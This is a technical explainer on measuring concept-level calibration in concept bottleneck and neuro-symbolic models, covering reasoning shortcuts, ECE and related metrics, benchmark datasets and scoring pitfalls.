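# Calibration of concept-level uncertainty in models that predict through concepts

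## Models that predict through concepts, and what their confidence refers to

Some machine-learning models first estimate which human-readable properties, called concepts, an input has, and then use those concepts to predict the final answer, called the label. For example, a model that classifies bird photographs might estimate "curved beak" and "red wing" before predicting the species. Concept calibration means that the model's confidence in its concept predictions matches how often those predictions are correct.

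Well-calibrated confidence in the label does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found models whose label predictions were accurate and well calibrated, but whose concept predictions were mostly wrong and made with near certainty. Anyone who wants to rely on the concepts therefore needs to know what the concept probabilities mean and where they come from.

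### From image to concepts to label

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) work through a simplified driving task in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps a dashcam image $x$ to a probability for each of three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. An inference layer then turns the concepts into a label, stop or go, using the rule that the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. For one image, the extractor outputs 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light.

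In general, write $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for a complete assignment of values to all $k$ concepts. The extractor supplies $p(c \mid x)$, the inference layer supplies $p(y \mid c)$, and the probability of a label $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The image appears only in the second factor. Once the concepts are known, nothing else in the image should affect the label. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on such models, point out that this assumption fails when the list of concepts is incomplete. When fixed rules settle the label, $p(y \mid c)$ is 1 for the assignments that entail $y$ and 0 for all others, and the formula shrinks to

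$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \text{ entails } y} p(c \mid x).$$

This needs the probability of a whole assignment, but the extractor gives one probability per concept. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) says the common practice is to treat the concepts as independent given the image and multiply their probabilities. The stopping rule doesn't use the green light concept, so four cases remain.

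| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three stopping cases add up to 0.92. Swapping the two inputs, so that red light gets 0.2 and pedestrian gets 0.9, gives the same total. The label probability depends only on the total probability of the stopping cases, however it is divided among them. This makes reasoning shortcuts possible, which are wrong mappings from images to concepts that still yield the right labels.

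The sum is trivial with three concepts, but with 112 yes-or-no concepts it has about $5 \times 10^{33}$ terms. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, avoids enumerating them by compiling the rules into a more compact structure. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) draws random concept assignments from the extractor's distribution and averages the resulting label predictions.

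### Concepts learned from annotations, and concepts learned from labels

Two families of model share this design, and they differ in what ties a concept to its name.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the first family its name. Their training data are triples of input, annotated concepts and label. They take an ordinary neural network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty whenever a unit disagrees with its annotation. A standard function (the sigmoid) squashes each unit's raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. The inference layer is learned too, often as a simple linear model. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

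- separately, with the inference layer learning from the true concepts;
- in sequence, with the inference layer learning from the extractor's predictions;
- jointly, which allows the model's version of a concept to drift from the annotation if the drift improves the label.

In the sequential and joint versions, the inference layer receives the raw scores, so the label probability is not literally the sum above. The sum does apply to the "hard" variant that Vandenhirtz and colleagues use, which passes on only yes-or-no values. This is partly to prevent leakage, in which the scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean.

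Neuro-symbolic predictors are the other family. A person writes the inference layer in advance as logical rules, and training usually adjusts only the extractor. Because annotating every concept is expensive, the training data contain only inputs and labels. Training raises $p(y \mid x)$ for the correct label without supervising the concepts directly. DeepProbLog computes the sum over assignments exactly. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so their label scores can differ from the sum unless the extractor is certain of one assignment.

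The distinction between the two kinds of model is less strict than these descriptions suggest. Knab and colleagues describe recent concept bottleneck models that do without human annotation, either by getting concept labels from pretrained vision-language models or by discovering the concepts in the data. Neuro-symbolic predictors can use concept annotations when they are available.

Still, the same probability means different things under the usual training methods. In a bottleneck trained on concept annotations, 0.9 for "red light" estimates how likely an annotator would be to mark a red light in the image. In a neuro-symbolic predictor trained on task labels alone, "red light" is the programmer's name for a variable in a rule. Its probability can be read as the chance of an actual red light only if the variable came to represent red lights during training, and the training data provide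 no direct way to check this.

### What a probability of 0.9 means

A given image either shows a red light or does not, so no single image can prove a prediction of 0.9 right or wrong. Calibration is a property of groups. Collect 1,000 images for which the extractor outputs 0.9 for red light. If the extractor is calibrated, about 900 of them contain one. The same condition applies to the label: among images to which the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.92, stopping should be correct about 92% of the time. In symbols, for every value $q$ that the model outputs,

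$$P\big(C_j = 1 \mid p(C_j = 1 \mid X) = q\big) = q \quad \text{(concept } j\text{)},$$

$$P\big(Y = y \mid p(y \mid X) = q\big) = q \quad \text{(label } y\text{)}.$$

These conditions are separate and apply to different groups of images. Testing the label condition requires a record of correct actions. Testing the concept condition requires someone to mark the red lights in the images, which is the work that label-only training was meant to avoid.

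Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, offer a way to picture calibration. Suppose we replaced the true answer to "is there a red light?" for each image with the toss of a coin weighted by the model's prediction. If the model is calibrated, an observer who sees only the predictions and the answers cannot tell the real answers from the coin tosses.

*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that this definition of calibration groups all inputs that receive the same predicted probability, even if their true probabilities differ, and requires only that the prediction match the group average. Suppose 30% of dashcam images contain a red light. An extractor that outputs 0.3 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help identify which images contain one. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025)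 also warns that calibrated probabilities may be too uniform to support a decision. Users therefore need discrimination as well, meaning higher confidence on correct predictions than on wrong ones.

For a concept with more than two values, such as a handwritten digit from 0 to 9, one must also choose which probabilities have to be calibrated. *CalArena* (2026) distinguishes top-class calibration, which requires only the probability of the most likely value to match how often that value is correct, from full calibration, which requires the whole list of ten probabilities to match the observed frequencies. A model can also be overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others. For example, the true frequency might be 0.5 where the model predicts 0.6, and 0.99 where it predicts 0.9.

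In work on neuro-symbolic predictors, "calibrated" often means more than calibration in the strict sense. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues require high confidence on concepts that the model has learned correctly and low confidence on the rest, which also involves some discrimination. They imagine a driving model that cannot tell pedestrians from red lights. One version is certain that each pedestrian is a red light, while another splits its probability equally between the two. Both are equally confused, but only in the second can a user see from the probabilities that "green light" is dependable and the other two concepts are not.

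### Why a wrong concept does harm behind a right label

People take the trouble to build these models because they want to use the concepts as well as the label.

One use of the concepts is to explain the model's decisions. If a car correctly stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light as the reason, the explanation is false, and an engineer who reads it will draw the wrong conclusion about what the system can detect.

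Concept confidence also matters when users correct a model. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with a model's help. The model reports a bone spur, but the radiologist recognises it as an artifact of the X-ray and changes that one value. The model then recomputes the severity. Such corrections, called interventions, take time, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues have the user start with the concepts whose probability is closest to 0.5. A wrong concept at 0.99 therefore comes near the end, and a busy user may never get to it.

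Correcting a concept score can also fail because the score measures something other than the named concept, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. If the score for "curved beak" tracks other signs of the species, the inference layer learns to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who looks at the beak and changes the score then gives the layer a value with a different meaning from the one it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues did not run interventions to test this argument.

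The harm is clearest when somebody reuses the concepts under new rules. Suppose an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the road. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights was harmless when both meant stop, but under the new rule it would send the ambulance forward with a pedestrian in the road.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested a version of this on synthetic traffic scenes. They scored labels by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. When the rules changed to allow for emergencies, DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. A plain neural network with no concept layer fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so a change of rules can lower scores for reasons other than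 confused concepts. Confused concepts are still the more likely cause in the two neuro-symbolic predictors, because those keep their rules separate from what the network has learned.

### The data sets

Research on concept confidence relies on a few data sets. All of them have concept annotations, at least for testing, because researchers need those to check whether a confident concept prediction is correct.

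In MNIST-Half, a model must predict the sum of two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 4. The digits are the concepts, and the rule is addition. Training includes only four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. These determine how to read 0 and 1, but they allow three consistent readings of 2, 3 and 4, such as reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3.

**MNIST-Even-Odd** uses all ten digits and pairs even with even and odd with odd. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. A model can misread any of the digits and still get the training sums right. For example, reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gives the correct sum for every training pair of even digits.

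**BDD-OIA** is the full-size version of the driving example, with real dashcam images of busy scenes. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced it with four actions (forward, stop, left and right) and 21 explanations for them, which later work treats as yes-or-no concepts. It has 16,082 training images and 4,572 test images, and its rules include the one that makes pedestrians and red lights interchangeable reasons to stop.

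CUB, the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues cut its 312 attributes to 112 and, to reduce noise, gave every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level values agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, though the individual annotations, made by one worker per image, also contain mistakes. The models of Koh and colleagues matched the species-level values about 97% of the time, which is hard to explain unless they inferred some attributes from the species. Calibration on CUB therefore depends on which set of labels the tester uses. A probability calibrated against the species-level values refers to what birds of that species usually look like, so it can be high for a leg colour even when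 the legs are not visible in the photograph.

**CEBaB** (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a text dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect of the meal at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, each marked positive, negative or unknown, and the label is a rating from one to five stars. "Unknown" means that the review expresses no view on that aspect, so a model can be quite certain, and correct, that the noise level is unknown.

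## Measuring whether confidence tracks concept correctness

Checking calibration means counting how often predictions with similar confidence are right. Several measures summarize these counts in a single number, but they test different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example one bin for 0.5 to 0.6, the next for 0.6 to 0.7, and so on. For each bin $B_m$, work out the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of predictions that are correct, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with fuller bins counting for more:

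$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 60 are right, and another 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, a model that was underconfident by the same amount would get the same score.

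For a yes-or-no concept, "confidence" can mean the probability that the concept is present or the probability that the chosen answer is right. If an extractor outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian", the first is 0.1 and the second is 0.9, because the chosen answer is "no pedestrian". The first is compared with how often pedestrians appear, and the second with how often the chosen answer is right. The results can differ. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.9 on 100 images, 80 of which show a pedestrian, and 0.1 on another 100, none of which do. The probability of a pedestrian is off by 0.1 in both groups, so the first method gives an ECE of 0.10. In the second method, all 200 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 180 of them are right, so the ECE is 0.

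It is also easy to confuse the probability that a concept is present with the confidence in the predicted answer when writing code. If pedestrians appear in 10% of images and the extractor outputs 0.1 every time, the answer "no pedestrian" is right 90% of the time. A program that compares the 0.1 with the 90% will report an ECE of 0.8 for a perfectly calibrated model. The definition in Marconato and colleagues' appendix sorts predictions by "predicted probability" and compares that with "accuracy", so we cannot tell from the wording alone which method they used.

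### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Applied to the 200 predictions above, with "the prediction is right" as the event, the score is 0.33 for the predictions at 0.9 and 0.24 for those at 0.6, which averages to 0.285. When all predictions in a group share one confidence, the score splits into two parts:

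$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\big(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)}_{\text{what remains uncertain}}.$$

Here the parts are 0.045 and 0.24. The second part shrinks when the groups differ sharply in accuracy, so a model can also improve its Brier score by separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

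For instance, if 90 of the 100 predictions at 0.9 had been right, the ECE in the example would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.165. A model that gave 0.75 to all 200 of these predictions would also have an ECE of 0, because 150 of them are right, but its Brier score would be 0.1875. But a single Brier score does not show which of its two parts made it high. It also depends on how common the concept is, so scores for rare and common concepts are not comparable.

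### What pooling hides

The simplest way to get a single calibration score for a model with many concepts is to pool the predictions for all concepts into the same bins.

Suppose an extractor gives a confidence of 0.9 to its answers on "green light" and "pedestrian" for every image. It is always right about green lights and right about pedestrians 80% of the time. Pooled together, the predictions are right 90% of the time, so the ECE is 0. But each concept has an ECE of 0.10 on its own, because the extractor is underconfident about green lights and overconfident about pedestrians. Its pedestrian predictions are wrong twice as often as the stated confidence implies.

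If every concept has the same number of predictions and the bins stay the same, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is at most the average of the separate concepts' ECEs. Within a bin, gaps between confidence and accuracy add up when they are in the same direction but cancel when they are in opposite directions. A high pooled ECE is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a low one is only weak evidence that the individual concepts are well calibrated.

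Marconato and colleagues use both approaches. On the MNIST tasks, they pool the two digits, which is reasonable insofar as the same network classifies both. But this also pools results across digit values, and on MNIST-Half the training sums determine only some of those values. On BDD-OIA, they compute an ECE for each of the 21 concepts and take the mean.

They also report BDD-OIA figures for three groups of concepts: nine that bear on going forward or stopping, six on turning left and six on turning right. For DeepProbLog, the mean ECE over all concepts is 0.84, but the group figures are 0.75, 0.59 and 0.79. An overall mean cannot be higher than every group's mean, so the group figures cannot be averages of the concepts' separate ECEs. The paper gives no formula for them, but computing a single ECE from the pooled predictions in each group would explain the pattern.

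This matters more for BEARS, the paper's own method, which averages several extractors trained to disagree about concepts. Its mean over all concepts is 0.58, compared with 0.14, 0.02 and 0.10 for the groups. Marconato and colleagues say the improvement is "even clearer" in the grouped figures. If those figures are pooled, part of the extra improvement may come from errors cancelling out.

Averaging the separate ECEs can hide a badly miscalibrated concept. If twenty concepts have an ECE of 0.05 and one has an ECE of 1.0, the average is still below 0.10. Reporting each concept's ECE in a table avoids this problem.

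#### Calibration of the whole set of concepts

Rules act on combinations of concepts, so one might also want the probability of a complete assignment to be calibrated. Calibrating each concept separately does not guarantee this. Suppose two concepts are each predicted with a confidence of 0.9 and are each right 90% of the time, so each has an ECE of 0. Multiplying the confidences gives a probability of 0.81 that both are right. But both are right 90% of the time if the mistakes always fall on the same images, and 80% of the time if the mistakes never fall on the same image.

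With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about 2.1 million possible assignments, too many to check the calibration of each on the 4,572 images in the BDD-OIA test set. One can instead check the most probable assignment for each image, comparing the model's confidence in it with how often all 21 values are right. This is a severe test, since even 21 independent predictions that are each right 95% of the time will all be right only 34% of the time.

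Another score is $-\log p(c \mid x)$, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the true concept assignment, averaged over test images. Lower is again better. Vandenhirtz and colleagues minimise it when training their stochastic concept bottleneck models, which represent correlations between concepts. In the two-concept example where mistakes always coincide, a model that represents this dependence scores 0.33, while one that multiplies separate probabilities scores 0.65. The score needs no bins and accounts for dependence, but like the Brier score it mixes calibration with discrimination.

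Published ECE figures usually ignore dependence between concepts, sometimes even when the model represents it. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) built the predictor in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* to capture these dependencies, but they computed its ECE from each concept's probability separately. Their model produces samples of concept assignments instead of probabilities, so they drew 1,000 samples per image and counted how often each value came up. With only eight samples, every estimated probability would be a multiple of one eighth, while an estimate near 0.9 from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.01.

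### Calibrated confidence that flags no errors

If pedestrians appear in 10% of images, an extractor that outputs a pedestrian probability of 0.1 for every image has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But it predicts "no pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9 on every image, including the 10% where that is wrong, so its confidence can't help a user choose which predictions to review.

This model lacks discrimination, which is most commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), applied to confidence and correctness. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right prediction ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The extractor that always outputs 0.1 gets 0.5 because every pair is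 tied.

In the calibrated example, 90 of 100 predictions are right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 are right at 0.6. The 150 right predictions and 50 wrong ones form 7,500 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 3,600 pairs, and the two are tied in another 3,300. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

If the confidences are inflated so that every 0.9 becomes 0.99 and every 0.6 becomes 0.95, their order doesn't change. The AUROC is still 0.70, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.22. By ECE, this model is much worse than the one that always outputs 0.1. In practice it may be more useful, because a small annotated sample is enough to learn that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 60% of the time and correct for it. This kind of correction can't help a model that gives every prediction the same confidence.

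Rank correlation similarly measures how closely the ranking of predictions by uncertainty matches their ranking by error, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example, it is about 0.35. It is most informative when errors vary in size, or when checking whether concepts with higher average uncertainty also have higher error rates.

A third approach is to withhold the least confident predictions and measure accuracy on the rest. The model in the example is right 75% of the time overall. If the half of its predictions at confidence 0.6 are withheld, accuracy on the rest is 90%. The model at the start of this section is right 60% of the time at both confidences, so withholding half its predictions this way leaves accuracy at 60%. This is probably the easiest measure for a user to interpret, since it shows how many predictions somebody would have to check by hand to reach a given accuracy.

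Pooling concepts can also inflate a model's scores on these measures. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.95 on "green light", where it is right 95% of the time, and always 0.6 on "pedestrian", where it is right 60% of the time. The AUROC is 0.5 within each concept but 0.75 when the concepts are pooled, because the model is more confident about the easier one. These confidences are enough to warn users not to trust the pedestrian concept as a whole, which is largely what Marconato and colleagues want from a model that has learned a reasoning shortcut, but they do not help anyone find the images in which the model missed a pedestrian.

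### Entropy, which needs no annotations

All the measures so far require someone to know the true concepts. Entropy does not. Marconato and colleagues compute it for each concept value $c$ by treating the value as a yes-or-no question and averaging over the images in a data set $D$:

$$H(c) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\Big], \qquad p = p(C = c \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms, an image contributes 0.69 when the model gives the value a probability of 0.5, about 0.06 when the probability is 0.99, and 0 when the model is certain.

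On MNIST-Half, where the correct pattern of uncertainty is known, BEARS gives high entropy to every digit except 0. The high entropy for 1 is correct, even though training settles how to read an image of 1. In one of the three readings that fit the training sums, every 3 becomes a 1, so a model that spreads its probability over all three readings should give some probability to 1 when given an image of a 3. The entropy of a concept value therefore reflects how far to trust the model when it predicts that value, not how well it reads images that contain it.

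High entropy is not good in itself, since a model can maximize it by outputting 0.5 for every yes-or-no concept. The MNIST-Half result is meaningful only because we can list the digit readings that fit the training sums and compare the model's predictions with them. Real photographs usually have no such list, so entropy measures how unsure the model is, but not whether it is unsure about the right things.

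| Measure | What it tests | Needs concept annotations |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | whether confidence matches accuracy on average | yes |
| Brier score | calibration and discrimination together | yes |
| AUROC | whether right predictions rank above wrong ones | yes |
| Rank correlation | whether error grows with uncertainty | yes |
| Accuracy after withholding | what a user gains by setting doubtful predictions aside | yes |
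| Per-concept entropy | how uncertain the model is | no |

### Bins, rare concepts and faulty annotations

The ECE depends on the choice of bins and can be too high or too low. When bins hold few predictions, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and these gaps do not cancel because the formula takes their absolute values. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9, the share it gets right will differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average, so its expected ECE is about 0.07. With 1,000 predictions, the figure drops below 0.01. Splitting the data by concept, which is needed to avoid the pooling problem, increases this bias because it leaves fewer predictions in each bin.

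Wide bins have the opposite effect, because errors in different directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet confidence is off by 0.09 in both halves, and the more confident half is less accurate. Putting the same number of predictions in each bin helps with empty bins, but no choice of bins removes both problems. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins at least shows whether the result depends on that number.

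Calibration is even harder to measure for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of the BDD-OIA test images, there are about 46 examples of it. An extractor that outputs 0 for every image finds none of them and has an F1 score of 0, yet its ECE is only 0.01. An extractor may also predict that a rare concept is present too few times for the accuracy of those predictions to be estimated reliably. If such predictions are right 80% of the time, the share that is right in a sample of ten will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average. Reports of a rare concept's ECE should therefore include how often the concept occurs and how often the model detects it.

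All of this assumes that the annotations are right. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, argue that they often are not. They cite an audit that found wrong class labels on 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and they expect concept annotations to be worse. Annotators get tired, and some concepts are subjective. Training also adds errors, because programs routinely crop images at random to create variety. If a crop removes a bird's beak but the "curved beak" annotation remains, the model learns to be confident about a concept that isn't visible in the image.

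Errors in the test annotations change the measured calibration. If an extractor has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, but 10% of the yes-or-no annotations are wrong at random, it will appear to be right 89% of the time, and its measured ECE will be about 0.10 instead of 0. If the training and test annotations contain the same systematic errors, as with the species-level values in CUB, a model can instead look better calibrated than it is because it has learned to reproduce them.

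### Two figures for one model

Marconato and colleagues report a concept ECE of 0.84 for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, while van Krieken and colleagues report 0.39. If the model is almost certain of every answer, an ECE of 0.84 means it gets about 16% of yes-or-no questions right, far worse than tossing a coin, and an ECE of 0.39 means it gets about 61% right.

According to the later paper's appendix, the difference comes from the scoring code. Van Krieken and colleagues obtained the results of the five original DeepProbLog runs and rescored them without retraining, so the data and the trained models are the same. Both papers also state the same formula, the mean of the ECEs computed for each concept. However, Van Krieken and colleagues report that they found bugs in how the original BEARS code, and that of the benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, calculated both F1 and ECE. The other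 scores changed too.

| BDD-OIA | Original scoring | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, label F1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepProbLog, concept F1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DeepProbLog, concept ECE | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| BEARS, label F1 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| BEARS, concept F1 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| BEARS, concept ECE | 0.58 | 0.16 |

They do not describe the bugs in their account of the metrics. Confusing the probability of a concept with the confidence in an answer could produce an ECE as high as 0.84, but other causes are possible. The rescored figures are better to quote because they come from people who had found faults in the earlier code. Other BDD-OIA results from the same code may need the same correction.

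BEARS has a lower concept ECE than DeepProbLog under either scoring, and the relative reduction grows from about 30% to nearly 60%. However, the concepts themselves look worse. DeepProbLog's concept F1 of 0.10 means that it hardly recognises most of them. BEARS is not much better at 0.19, so its concepts are still not good enough to use despite the lower ECE.

Rescoring left the MNIST-Half figures almost unchanged, but the ECE values look too high. DeepProbLog classifies 43% of the digits correctly on this dataset. If it were completely certain of every digit, its ECE would be 0.57, the share it gets wrong, but the reported value is 0.69. Under the standard formula, this could happen only if the model were nearly certain of its wrong digits and had an average confidence of at most about 0.72 in its right ones. For sums that do not occur in training, the accuracy is 39% and the ECE is 0.87,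 which would require an average confidence of about 0.33 or less in the right digits. Such low confidence is hard to reconcile with Marconato and colleagues' description of the model as very confident about its concepts. The figures probably depart from the stated formula in some way. They are still usable for comparing methods within one table, but 0.69 is probably not the literal distance between confidence and accuracy.

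### What a sound report of concept calibration contains

Most of these problems are cheap to avoid. A reader can judge a claim about concept calibration if the paper provides the following:

- The exact event behind each probability, the number and edges of the bins, and the scoring code, along with its output on a toy case. An extractor that always outputs 0.1 for a concept with a frequency of 10% should get an ECE of 0. A test like this takes a minute and would catch some of the bugs that matter most.
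- A row for each concept with its ECE, its F1 and the number of test images that contain it. Averages and pooled figures can follow. If rules combine the concepts, the paper should also say how often the most probable complete assignment is right, and how confident the model was in it.
- At least one measure of discrimination, calculated within each concept as well as across them, next to the score of a model that always outputs the concept's frequency.
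- The source of the annotations, whether they describe the individual image, and an estimate of how many are wrong.
- The spread over several training runs. DeepProbLog's original ECE for the left-turn concepts was 0.59, plus or minus 0.32 over five runs, so a single run could have supported almost any conclusion.
- Separate results for combinations of concepts that do not occur in training. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's concept accuracy is only four percentage points lower on such combinations, but its reported concept ECE is higher by 0.18.

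## Why a correct and calibrated label does not vouch for the concepts

Three premises are enough to explain how a neuro-symbolic predictor can have accurate, well-calibrated labels and still be certain of the wrong concepts:

- Training changes the concept extractor only in ways that raise the probability of the correct label.
- Under the rules, several assignments of concept values lead to that label.
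- The extractor is flexible enough to learn a wrong assignment.

When several concept assignments fit the same label, training can end with right or wrong concepts without changing label accuracy. The model's confidence in its concepts is also undetermined. As Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, the label likelihood does not depend on how the model divides probability among the assignments that fit the label. One model might put all of that probability on the correct assignment, another might put it all on a wrong one, and a third might spread it evenly. If the total is the same on every image, the three models have the same label accuracy, ECE and Brier score, and more label tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

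### Reasoning shortcuts in the driving example

In their 2026 overview of the subject, Marconato and colleagues describe what an extractor has learned as a map $\alpha$. It takes the true concept assignment $c$ of an image and returns the assignment that the extractor predicts. The inference layer is another map, $\beta$, from assignments to labels. In the simplest case, where images show their concepts unambiguously and the rules give each assignment one label, a reasoning shortcut is any learnable map $\alpha$ that changes at least one assignment and still satisfies

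$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

for every assignment $c$ that occurs in the training data.

Under the stopping rule, six of the eight possible concept assignments mean stop, and the two with neither a red light nor a pedestrian mean go. A map keeps every label right as long as it sends each stop assignment to a stop assignment and each go assignment to a go assignment. There are $6^6 \times 2^2 = 186{,}624$ such maps. One leaves every assignment unchanged, and the other 186,623 are reasoning shortcuts.

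With one shortcut, the model reports every pedestrian as a red light. With another it swaps the two, and with a third it reports both whenever either is present. Many shortcuts also get green lights wrong, because the rule doesn't use them. Descriptions of the example usually say the model learns green lights correctly, but that requires another rule connecting them to the label. The count is for training data that already includes all eight assignments, so collecting more labelled images would not remove any of the shortcuts.

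A model can also mix shortcuts, so for an image with a pedestrian and no red light, it can give "pedestrian" any probability from 0 to 1 and still give "stop" a probability of 1.

### What makes shortcuts possible

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts a task has.

- The rules. Suppose there are two yes-or-no concepts, each worth 0 or 1. If the label is $2C_1 + C_2$, each of the four assignments has its own label, so correct labels force correct concepts. If the label is "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three assignments share a label and the model can confuse them.
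- The combinations of concepts in the training data. If a model learns to add digits from only 4+5=9 and 3+2=5, it can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. Adding 5+5=10 and 5+3=8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading.
- The training objective. In the wrong reading above, 2 and 5 both become 4. An objective that also requires the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts would penalise this, because a 4 can't be turned back into both digits. It would not penalise a model that consistently swaps two digits.
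- The architecture of the extractor. A network that looks at each digit separately cannot let its reading of one depend on the other. For the exclusive-or of two bits, using one such network for both bits cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. A dashcam scene does not divide so neatly into separate inputs.

When the label is $2C_1 + C_2$, it determines the whole concept assignment. If the full list of label probabilities is calibrated, the probabilities of the assignments are too, so in this case the label is good evidence about the concepts. Most tasks differ because the label usually summarises a larger number of concepts. BDD-OIA has about 2.1 million possible concept assignments and only 16 combinations of its four actions, an average of about 131,000 assignments per combination.

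### Overconfident concepts on MNIST-Half

The argument shows only that confident mistakes are possible. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues tested whether they happen by training three standard neuro-symbolic predictors, DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, on MNIST-Half without BEARS or any other remedy. In Semantic Loss, a neural network predicts both the concepts and the label, and training adds a penalty when the two conflict with the rules. The figures are averages over five runs.

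| Predictor | Label accuracy | Label ECE | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | at least 90% | 0.02 | about 43% | 0.69 |
| Semantic Loss | at least 90% | 0.01 | about 43% | 0.71 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | at least 90% | 0.02 | about 43% | 0.70 |

More than half of the digits are wrong, even though the label scores are excellent. The concept ECEs are probably inflated, but even the 0.57 expected of a model that is certain of every digit would be very poor, and a reader could not detect this problem from the label scores.

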